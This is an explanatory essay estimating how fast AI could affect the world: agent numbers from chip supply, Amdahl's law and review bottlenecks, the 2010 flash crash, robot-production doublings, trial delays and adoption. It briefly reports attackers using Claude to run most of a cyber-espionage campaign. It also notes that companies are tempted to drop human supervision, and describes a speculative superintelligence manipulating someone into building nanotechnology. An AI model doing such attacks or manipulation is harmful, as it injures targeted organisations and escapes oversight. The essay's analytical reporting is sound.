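*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027. The supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye used the shipments to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Using today's most capable models, these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so these figures imply about 33 to 167 million agents. With a more efficient model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

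The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye compare hours of work without accounting for its quality, and delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips unused for a while.

Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI estimate from November, found that AI chips' total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At that rate, capacity to run 100 million copies of a model would grow to 460 million in a year. Capacity can grow faster than computing power because chips generating text often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, so better memory lets them run more agents. NVIDIA says one of its newer systems runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as an older one, although that is a best-case figure from the seller.

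The number of copies that can run at once also depends a lot on how much each agent has to read. In its May analysis, Epoch AI calculated how much text a trillion-parameter model could write if it ran on all of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the model could write 20 billion tokens a second, enough for about 570 million copies writing 35 tokens per second each. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, as when an agent works on a large program, it could write 500 million tokens a second, enough for only 14 million copies.

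Most of those chips are already in use. Epoch AI's rough evidence suggests that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing 3.4-fold. Someone who wanted to put ten million extra agents on an urgent problem would have to outbid other customers or divert chips from other uses. Developers may also use the new capacity to run larger models, which would leave them with fewer copies.

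### How quickly copies share what they learn

A trained AI model can be copied in the time it takes to transfer a file, whereas each new surgeon has to be trained separately. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical person who is very capable, thinks 60 times as fast, can make instant copies of themselves and shares whatever one copy learns with all the others.

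Copies of current AI systems can only partly share what they learn. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so an agent records what it discovers on a job in notes. Another copy can read the notes within seconds, but it has to read them again for each new job. If 100 agents each write a 500-token summary of their findings, each agent has 50,000 tokens to read. With 10,000 agents, each would have five million tokens to read, so a person or another agent has to decide what is worth passing on. Long inputs also reduce how many agents can run on the same chips.

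Developers can put the lessons into the weights with further training. The improvement then reaches every copy, but training and testing take much longer than sending a message. Mistakes also reach every copy. If a hundred people check a contract, one of them may notice a problem that the others missed, whereas a hundred copies of one model are more likely to all miss it.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job makes the other parts matter more. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about machines with many processors, and it is now known as Amdahl's law:

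speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

- p is the share of the original time that goes on work that AI can speed up.
- s is how many times faster that work becomes.

Suppose a bank needs a change to its payment software. Programming takes 36 hours, an automatic test takes one hour, and getting a manager's approval takes three. The test and the approval, which make up a tenth of the total time, can't be hurried, so p is 0.9.

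| Speed-up of the programming | Total time | Speed-up of the whole job | Share of the time spent on testing and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | None | 10% |
| 10 times | 7.6 hours | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 4.4 hours | 9.2 times | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 4.04 hours | 9.9 times | 99% |

Even if the programming took no time, the job would still take four hours, so it could never be more than ten times as fast.

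The bank could get round this by dropping the approval. When people write the code, that saves three hours out of 40, which is hardly worth the risk. When AI writes the code 100 times as fast, it cuts the job from 4.4 hours to 1.4. So the faster AI gets, the larger the share of time a company saves by removing human supervision.

Outside systems, tests and distance also cause delays. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel through 10,000 km of optical fibre, so a request to a server that far away takes at least a tenth of a second to get a reply. The next table shows how much a model could write during such delays at 35 tokens per second.

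| Delay | Tokens a model could write while waiting |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a second for a reply from 10,000 km away | 3 or 4 |
| Ten minutes for a person to approve an action | 21,000 |
| Twelve hours for an overnight test | 1.5 million |
| Three days for a bank transfer over a weekend | 9 million |

Network delay hardly matters to an agent that sends one email. An agent that makes 10,000 requests, each depending on the last reply, would spend at least 17 minutes waiting, though its operator could avoid most of that by running it closer to the server. Tests can be harder to shorten. Some programs slowly use up memory and crash only after a day of normal use. Engineers can simulate heavier use to find the fault sooner, but they have to trust that the simulation is realistic. AI research experiments, laboratory work and building factories also take time.

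Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. With more copies, the bank could make 50 changes to its software in the same four hours, so total output could grow even though no single change would finish sooner. However, the manager would then have 50 changes to approve.

### Records, proofs and manuscripts

AI reportedly helped set two factoring records in September 2026. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. The record for the public RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number on 3 September. Lu works at the AI company Cognition and had help from AI agents, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo). Sixteen days later, Weis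 published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with the help of Claude, in *RSA-896* (2026).

Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip also used for AI. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) says the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or around 1,100 GPUs running the whole time. Faster programming would not have shortened those ten days without more chips or more efficient software.

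The gap between 2020 and 2026 isn't a fair measure of how long people would have needed, because the prizes for factoring these numbers ended in 2007 and few people were trying. The records show that one person with an AI agent and many idle chips can now do a specialist's job quickly. They don't mean that ordinary RSA encryption is about to fail, because the 2048-bit version is still out of reach of conventional computers, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Factoring a 2048-bit number would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, by the standard formula for the best known method, or roughly a million years on a million of the same GPUs. Breaking it sooner would take a better method or a quantum computer.

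Proving properties of software has become faster, partly because computers can check the proofs. Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs about the security of 123 open-source software libraries, in a joint project with a company called Theorem. By comparison, experts took 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. The seL4 proof covers much more, since it shows that the whole program does what its specification requires. Some of the new proofs show only that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof line by line, which removes one of the slowest steps, but people still have to decide whether it proves the property they care about.

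Human checking takes up more of the time in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves about 400 without it. If each of those takes a mathematician two weeks to check, checking them all would take one person about 15 years. Four hundred mathematicians could finish in two weeks, but only if they all had the right expertise and were available.

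### When fast output has fast effects

An AI's output has an effect only when a person or a machine acts on it. If an AI agent writes 1,000 changes to a company's program in a day and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, the reviewer can check only 32 in an eight-hour day. The company can wait for the reviews, hire more reviewers or let a computer approve the changes.

People could more easily skip reviewing AI output if it were usually good enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test from 17 November 2026 in which none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real work tasks. A fast agent whose output falls short can create extra work for the people who have to correct it.

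AI can still have effects quickly where people can start using a tool on their own. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians could start using AI without new equipment or anyone's permission, which isn't true of a hospital that wants to change how it prescribes drugs.

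Cyberattacks are more worrying because attackers don't ask for their targets' approval. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic took ten days to establish the full extent of the campaign, though it banned accounts and warned victims as it went. Despite the speed of the attacks, only a few succeeded.

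More capable models have not yet made cyber incidents noticeably more common for the public. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. This is mildly reassuring, but the survey could easily miss attacks on companies or unnoticed data theft.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets have let computers trade without human approval for decades. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

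At 2:32 pm, on a day when investors were already nervous, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This increased the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers trade many times a second) exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their overall holdings.

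At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. Individual shares kept falling for longer because the pause didn't cover them. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Researchers still argue about how much the fund's program contributed to the crash, but no supervisor could have understood what was happening and intervened during those 14 seconds. The five-second pause worked because the exchange had set the rule in advance and a computer applied it.

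Regulators extended the idea in June 2010, when US exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. A later rule stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. The pause gives people time to read the news, find faulty programs and decide whether they still want to sell.

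An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers. AI agents send emails, edit code and move money through the systems of thousands of separate companies, so nobody could pause them all at once. A company that runs its own model could cut off the agents that use it, but not agents that run on a downloaded model. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models are only six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability.

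## How fast AI can change the physical world

An AI agent can order a thousand tonnes of steel in a second, but the steel may take weeks to arrive, and then someone has to cut, weld and assemble it. AI could speed up this work by directing people or controlling machines. If the machines also built more machines, physical production might grow very fast.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, estimates how fast AI could change the physical world. An industrial explosion is a period in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating rate. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to start after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it is trained, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. In their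 account, people first work under AI's direction, then robots take over the physical work, and eventually very small machines build things faster than large ones can.

### People working under AI's direction

The first stage needs no new robots. A worker assembling a pump could wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and AI could watch the work and point out mistakes as they happen. AI could also plan deliveries so that the next part arrives on time. Forethought estimates the effect on output by multiplying three gains:

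| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 times | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to manual work |

That makes twelve, which Forethought rounds to about ten. Multiplying the first two figures probably counts some of the gain twice, because top firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. The last figure fits a rich country with many office workers, but manual workers already outnumber office workers worldwide, so the manual workforce couldn't double everywhere. Materials could also run short, since a bricklayer with perfect instructions can't lay twice as many bricks if the brickworks is at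 full capacity.

A tenfold increase therefore looks optimistic, though even a doubling within a few years would be extremely fast by historical standards. The increase would also happen only once, because people can only become so efficient, and further growth would depend on robots.

### Robots that build robots

A group of factories can copy itself even if no single robot can, as long as some factories make motors, others make machine tools, and robots do all the work in each. Forethought makes two rough estimates of how long such a system would take to double with today's machinery and plenty of AI to run it.

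The first estimate compares the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturers added in 2022 with the $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment they used. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, manufacturing could double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

The second asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself:

1. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year.
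2. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive as an average worker, does six times as much. Its work is worth $240,000 a year.
3. The robot costs about $100,000, so it pays for itself in five months.
4. Companies would soon have to build new factories, and building quickly costs more. This raises the estimate to between one and two years.
5. AI would replace the paid office work that goes into making a robot, which brings the estimate back to about a year.

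Forethought puts less weight on this second method, which values robots' work at today's wages even though those wages would fall if robots became plentiful. The note's appendix also reaches a looser conclusion, that early doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades", so one year is near the fast end of the note's range.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches about the same figure without using wages in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and what equipment each held. The tables show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Binder replaced the workers with robots and computer chips and calculated the fastest rate at which the system could expand. At that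 rate, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output.

An example shows why this is so much faster than today's growth. Suppose an economy has machines and buildings worth $300, of which $15 wear out each year, and it produces $100 of goods and services a year. If people consume $80, the other $20 replaces what wore out and adds $5, so the economy grows by 1.7%. If the whole $100 went into machines and buildings, their total value would grow by 28% a year and double in under three years. Nobody does this now because there would be no workers to run the extra machines. Binder's economy grows faster still, since it would mostly make machinery, materials and energy rather than houses and shops. Such an economy would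 double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

All of this depends on full automation, because even a few tasks left for people could limit the speed-up, as in Amdahl's law. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. Retraining could still take a while, though, because a displaced lorry driver can't immediately maintain chip-making equipment.

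### Ten doublings

If the number of robots doubled every year, it would multiply by 1,024 in ten years. The five million industrial robots of 2025 would become five billion, more than the number of people with jobs.

Growth could also speed up, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots become half as hard to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. After looking at cost trends in other industries, Forethought expects this to happen after between one and five doublings. For the economy as a whole the figure is about three, which makes each doubling roughly 20% shorter than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

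| Doublings before robots become half as hard to make | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never do | The same | 10 years | 1 year |
| About 5 | 13% less | 5.8 years | 15 weeks |
| About 3 | 20% less | 4.5 years | 7 weeks |
| 1 | 50% less | 2 years | 17 hours |

The bottom row soon stops making sense because it has the world's factories doubling in 17 hours, which nobody knows how to do. In the row above it, the first three doublings take 2.4 of the 4.5 years, so early delays matter a lot. If the first doubling took four years instead of one, the whole process would take about 18 years.

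### Very small machines

Large machines can work only up to a certain speed, so Forethought's last stage relies on small ones. Small things can grow faster partly because they have more surface for their size and can take in material through it. Some bacteria double in number within hours, fruit flies can double in days, and rats take about six weeks in good conditions. A useful machine would have to follow complicated instructions, so Forethought gives more weight to the doubling times of animals with brains and suggests that robots could eventually double in number in days or weeks. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss doubling times of about a week in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

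The Earth receives enough energy for the number of robots to double many times. If robots were as efficient as the human body, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many humanoids as manufacturers had made by 2025. Forethought calculates that falling costs would cut the doubling time to hours before the robot population got that large. The calculation extrapolates cost trends from ordinary industries across a billionfold increase in production, so it is weak evidence for any particular speed.

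Biological growth rates don't limit how fast industry could grow. Evolution favours animals that survive predators and hunger, and it has never selected for building factories, so engineers might do better. Growth powered by sunlight can also be faster than current solar panels allow. The panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, while duckweed, a floating plant, can double in about two days.

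Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, but this is only weak evidence of how fast a whole economy could double. Fruit flies in a laboratory eat food that people prepare, and they only have to make more fruit flies. Machines that replaced industry would have to make computer chips and power stations as well as more machines.

The most ambitious proposals involve nanotechnology, here meaning machines that build objects with atomic precision. The engineer Eric Drexler described possible designs in the 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, objected that such a machine's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too bulky to handle other atoms one at a time, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build precise structures without anything like fingers.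 Smalley answered that these work in water and can't make steel or a crystal of silicon.

Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves. People disagree about whether engineers could make ones that produce the full range of industrial goods. Nobody has built the general-purpose machine Drexler had in mind, so any estimate of its doubling time is a guess.

### Robot production so far

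Robots are multiplying much more slowly than that. The most recent doubling that Forethought could cite in 2025 had taken six years. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that the number of industrial robots in use grew by 9% in 2025. At that rate it would double in eight years. Factories installed over 600,000 robots that year, but roughly a third of these only replaced old ones going out of service. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, which would be steady rather than explosive growth. China's stock of industrial robots has grown faster, passing one million in 2021 and two million in 2024, according to China Daily (2025).

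Newer kinds of robot are growing more quickly, as Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found:

| Type | Production in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

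Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend in humanoid robots, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Later figures support their caution. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 60% were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Those last two groups add up to about 4,000 robots. Factories install roughly 75 times that many ordinary industrial robots in six months.

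Even the total is uncertain. Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* an industry count for China alone that is almost double Counterpoint's worldwide figure. Counting robots on wheels as humanoids could make a big difference to the total. Either way, sales have grown much faster than the useful work humanoids do, so the six-month doubling time is weak evidence of how soon they could start building each other.

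### What would slow the start

Demand for robots could rise suddenly if they learned to do most manual jobs. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier shocks to see how quickly manufacturers might respond. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but the United States still needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on world production of small piloted drones, which went from growing 1.11-fold a year to 1.32-fold. Similar shocks could cut the doubling time for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months.

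Building new factories would cause the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after work on the site started. Denain and Rivière think that six to nine months is possible in China if cost is not a constraint, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing car plant in the West can take as little as six to ten months. Finding workers would be easier. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 very large factories, with perhaps 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

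Some components would run short too. A motor spins fast but with little force, so most robot joints need a set of precision gears, called a reducer, that trades speed for force. The world makes about three million of one important type of reducer each year, and a simple humanoid needs six of them. Even if every one went into a humanoid, there would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras and batteries are much less of a problem, because other industries already buy them in enormous numbers.

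Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand took off at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. Ten million robots working day and night would work as many hours as 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, or a little over 1% of the world's workers. Because these estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots, they are a better guide to the first three years than to the next ten.

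Binder also expects a slow start. Even if artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost) arrived today, the economy's total output would take several years to double. The economy makes few of the machine tools that robot factories need, and investors would have to outbid other buyers for them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

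Binder is less worried about raw materials. Mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could pay much more for minerals without slowing much. Cheap oil would run out after output had grown severalfold, and an economy that also gave up coal and gas would take closer to two years than one to double. New mines have also often been slow to open, taking over a decade to go from discovery to production. AI or a determined government might shorten the exploration, financing and permitting that take up much of that time, but the digging takes time too.

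Chips could be a tighter limit, since the robots and the AI that controls them both need chips. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Data centres can be built much faster. xAI said it built the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building and chips from plants that other companies had spent years building.

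Some of these delays would shrink if growth became very fast. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview with Binder, explains why cheap, disposable infrastructure would make sense in a fast-growing economy. If capacity doubles every year, a ten-year-old factory provides only about a thousandth of the total, so building it to last 50 years would waste construction time and materials.

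### Delays that more thinking may not remove

Scientists also have to wait for experiments. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei asks how much this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could achieve, and lists five things that would limit it:

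- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **A lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but accelerators don't provide enough data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
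- **Human constraints.** Laws, ethics and people's habits all slow change.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

Even with these limits, adding more or better thinking can speed up progress. Economists would call the extra progress, with everything else unchanged, the returns to intelligence. These returns are low when researchers are waiting for cells to grow and high when they have overlooked a good idea.

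Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. A few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, arguably drive over half of the field's progress, and biologists make about one of them a year. The same people often make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists found CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

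The CRISPR example also shows the limits of faster discovery. Researchers demonstrated it as a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. Even if AI had produced the idea 20 years earlier, much of the 11 years of work that followed would still have involved cells, animals and patients. Successful ideas that could have come earlier are also easy to find in hindsight, but there is no comparable record of clever ideas that failed.

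Amodei allows for this by claiming a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one. Suppose a treatment needs eight rounds of animal experiments, each taking three months and depending on the last. A thousand laboratories could test a thousand ideas in each round, but the eighth round would still end after two years. AI could finish sooner only by shortening the rounds or learning enough from each to need fewer.

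### How many experiments would a superintelligence need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence could manage with very few observations. In the 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. In this view, people needed centuries of observations because they use evidence poorly. Yudkowsky later suggested that a superintelligence could design proteins, order them from a commercial laboratory, and persuade someone to mix them into the beginnings of a nanotechnology factory.

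However, thinking of a theory is easier than knowing that it is true. For a falling apple, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by around one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. Any mind choosing between them would need much more precise measurements, such as astronomers' records of Mercury's orbit. A design for a protein machine has a similar problem if it depends on details of chemistry that nobody has measured.

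The best evidence for Yudkowsky's side is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It often replaces months of laboratory work with a short calculation, but it learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined experimentally over several decades. So AI can sometimes skip new experiments, at least where people have already done many similar ones. That supports Amodei's hope that simulations will replace some tests, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could make a new technology work reliably on the first attempt.

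Automated laboratories could speed up experiments. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, in 17 days. Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials, because its software had misidentified many of the products.

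In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more useful result. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, and it designed over 36,000 chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, cutting the cost by 40%. The reactions were small and quick, so the laboratory could run thousands at once and GPT-5 could learn from each batch. A drug that takes a year to affect patients can't be tested this quickly, even if robots work all night and save the hours that people spend moving liquids between dishes.

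### Clinical trials

Drugs usually go through three phases of trials in people. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, gives typical lengths of several months for the first phase, up to two years for the second, and one to four years for the third. Amodei accepts that some of this is bureaucracy, but argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Researchers need a lot of patients to tell a small benefit from chance. For a trial that compares recovery rates, a standard approximation is:

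patients in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' recovery rates, and d is the difference between them. A trial of the size the formula gives has an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If half of patients recover without the drug, each group needs about 1,600 people when 55% recover with it, but only about 40 when 80% do. AI that designed much better drugs could therefore make trials much smaller.

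Smaller trials aren't always shorter. A trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years, however good the drug is. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign of success instead, such as a shrinking tumour, but they must first show that the sign predicts survival. Waiting for results is a particular problem with drugs against ageing, which Amodei says will need faster ways of measuring whether they work.

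The Covid-19 vaccines are the best case for optimism. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the United States authorised the vaccine that December. Faster design could have saved two days at most. The trials moved quickly because governments paid for everything at once and the disease was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough cases to compare. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months, and that future drugs might take about a year from start to finish. At that speed, companies could make enormous progress by running thousands of trials at the same time, but people outside the trials would still wait about a year for each drug.

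### How long adoption takes

A technology that works can take decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of electric power, which had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by switching to electric power alone. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. They had to learn how to make these changes by trial and error.

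Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to run into similar obstacles. Much of what a company knows isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace. Organisations are also slow to trust new methods where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

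Binder replies that AGI would spread more like a supply of skilled workers than like electricity. A factory that installs electric motors has to reorganise to benefit, while a new employee learns how the factory already works. People have also taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison with computers because a computer was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. Their objection is fair for the early adoption figures, but those figures are now over two years old. AI agents can now do much longer tasks, so the early figures are a poor guide to how much people use AI at work today.

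Part of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep specifying and supervising the work, which would limit adoption to the speed at which people can change. Binder has in mind AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, including redesigning the factory. New companies could also build automated factories instead of waiting for old ones to convert. If AI falls somewhat short of this, the electricity comparison becomes much stronger, because people would still have to work out which tasks to hand over and how to check the results.

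Binder also argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is reasonable when forecasting the date, but those few years would be very useful to a government trying to retrain workers or write safety rules.

Governments could also slow adoption deliberately. Amodei says that regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, even though it works well. Binder doubts that rules could hold back an automated economy for long, because the countries that allowed it would soon become far richer and better armed than the rest. No country without nuclear power stations fell behind like that, but if an automated economy doubled its output every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival.

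## Predicting what a more capable system will bring about

Even if we knew exactly how fast automated factories could multiply, we would still want to know what the AI in charge of them would do. Vernor Vinge doubted that people could know this, and in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

According to an argument now named after Vinge, anyone who could predict a chess engine's every move would be as strong a player as the engine. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, extends the argument to any domain too complicated for perfect play. A weak player can still predict some moves, such as an obvious recapture.

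One reader objected, correctly, that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone checking one position a minute would need 380 years to reproduce a single second of its search. A second computer running the same program could predict the moves in time. AI developers do something similar when they test a model before release, but they can test it only in the situations they think of.

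### Predicting the winner

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the result of a more capable system's moves is often predictable, even though the moves themselves are not. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) imagines Garry Kasparov, who had recently retired as the world's top chess player, playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and he would guess the same next move for either. He still expects Kasparov to win, and believing that Kasparov is the better player largely means expecting him to win.

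Chess ratings put numbers on such predictions. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use, a player's expected score in a game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's lead in rating points. A win counts as one point and a draw as half.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Points scored for each point the opponent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
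| 400 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 |

The ratings come entirely from past results, so a forecaster who has never learned the rules of chess can use the formula. It also works for two players who have never met. If Ana outscores Ben ten to one and Ben outscores Carl ten to one, the formula predicts that Ana will outscore Carl a hundred to one.

Predicting the stronger player's moves is much harder than predicting the result. Someone who could guess each move with 50% accuracy would have about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row. As the stronger player's rating lead grows from 400 points to 800, the result becomes easier to predict, but the moves usually become harder for a weak player to guess.

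### Strong players and random ones

Unpredictable moves are not in themselves a sign of strength. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* illustrate this with an imaginary chess opponent. Yudkowsky assigns a probability to every move Kasparov might make in a position, and a computer picks a move at random using those probabilities. On any single turn, Yudkowsky's forecast is the same for the computer as for Kasparov.

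Over a whole game, Kasparov and the computer play very differently. Suppose that on each turn Yudkowsky gives a total probability of 5% to moves that are blunders, because he can't see what is wrong with them. Kasparov sees the problem and avoids these moves, but the computer has only a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without playing one.

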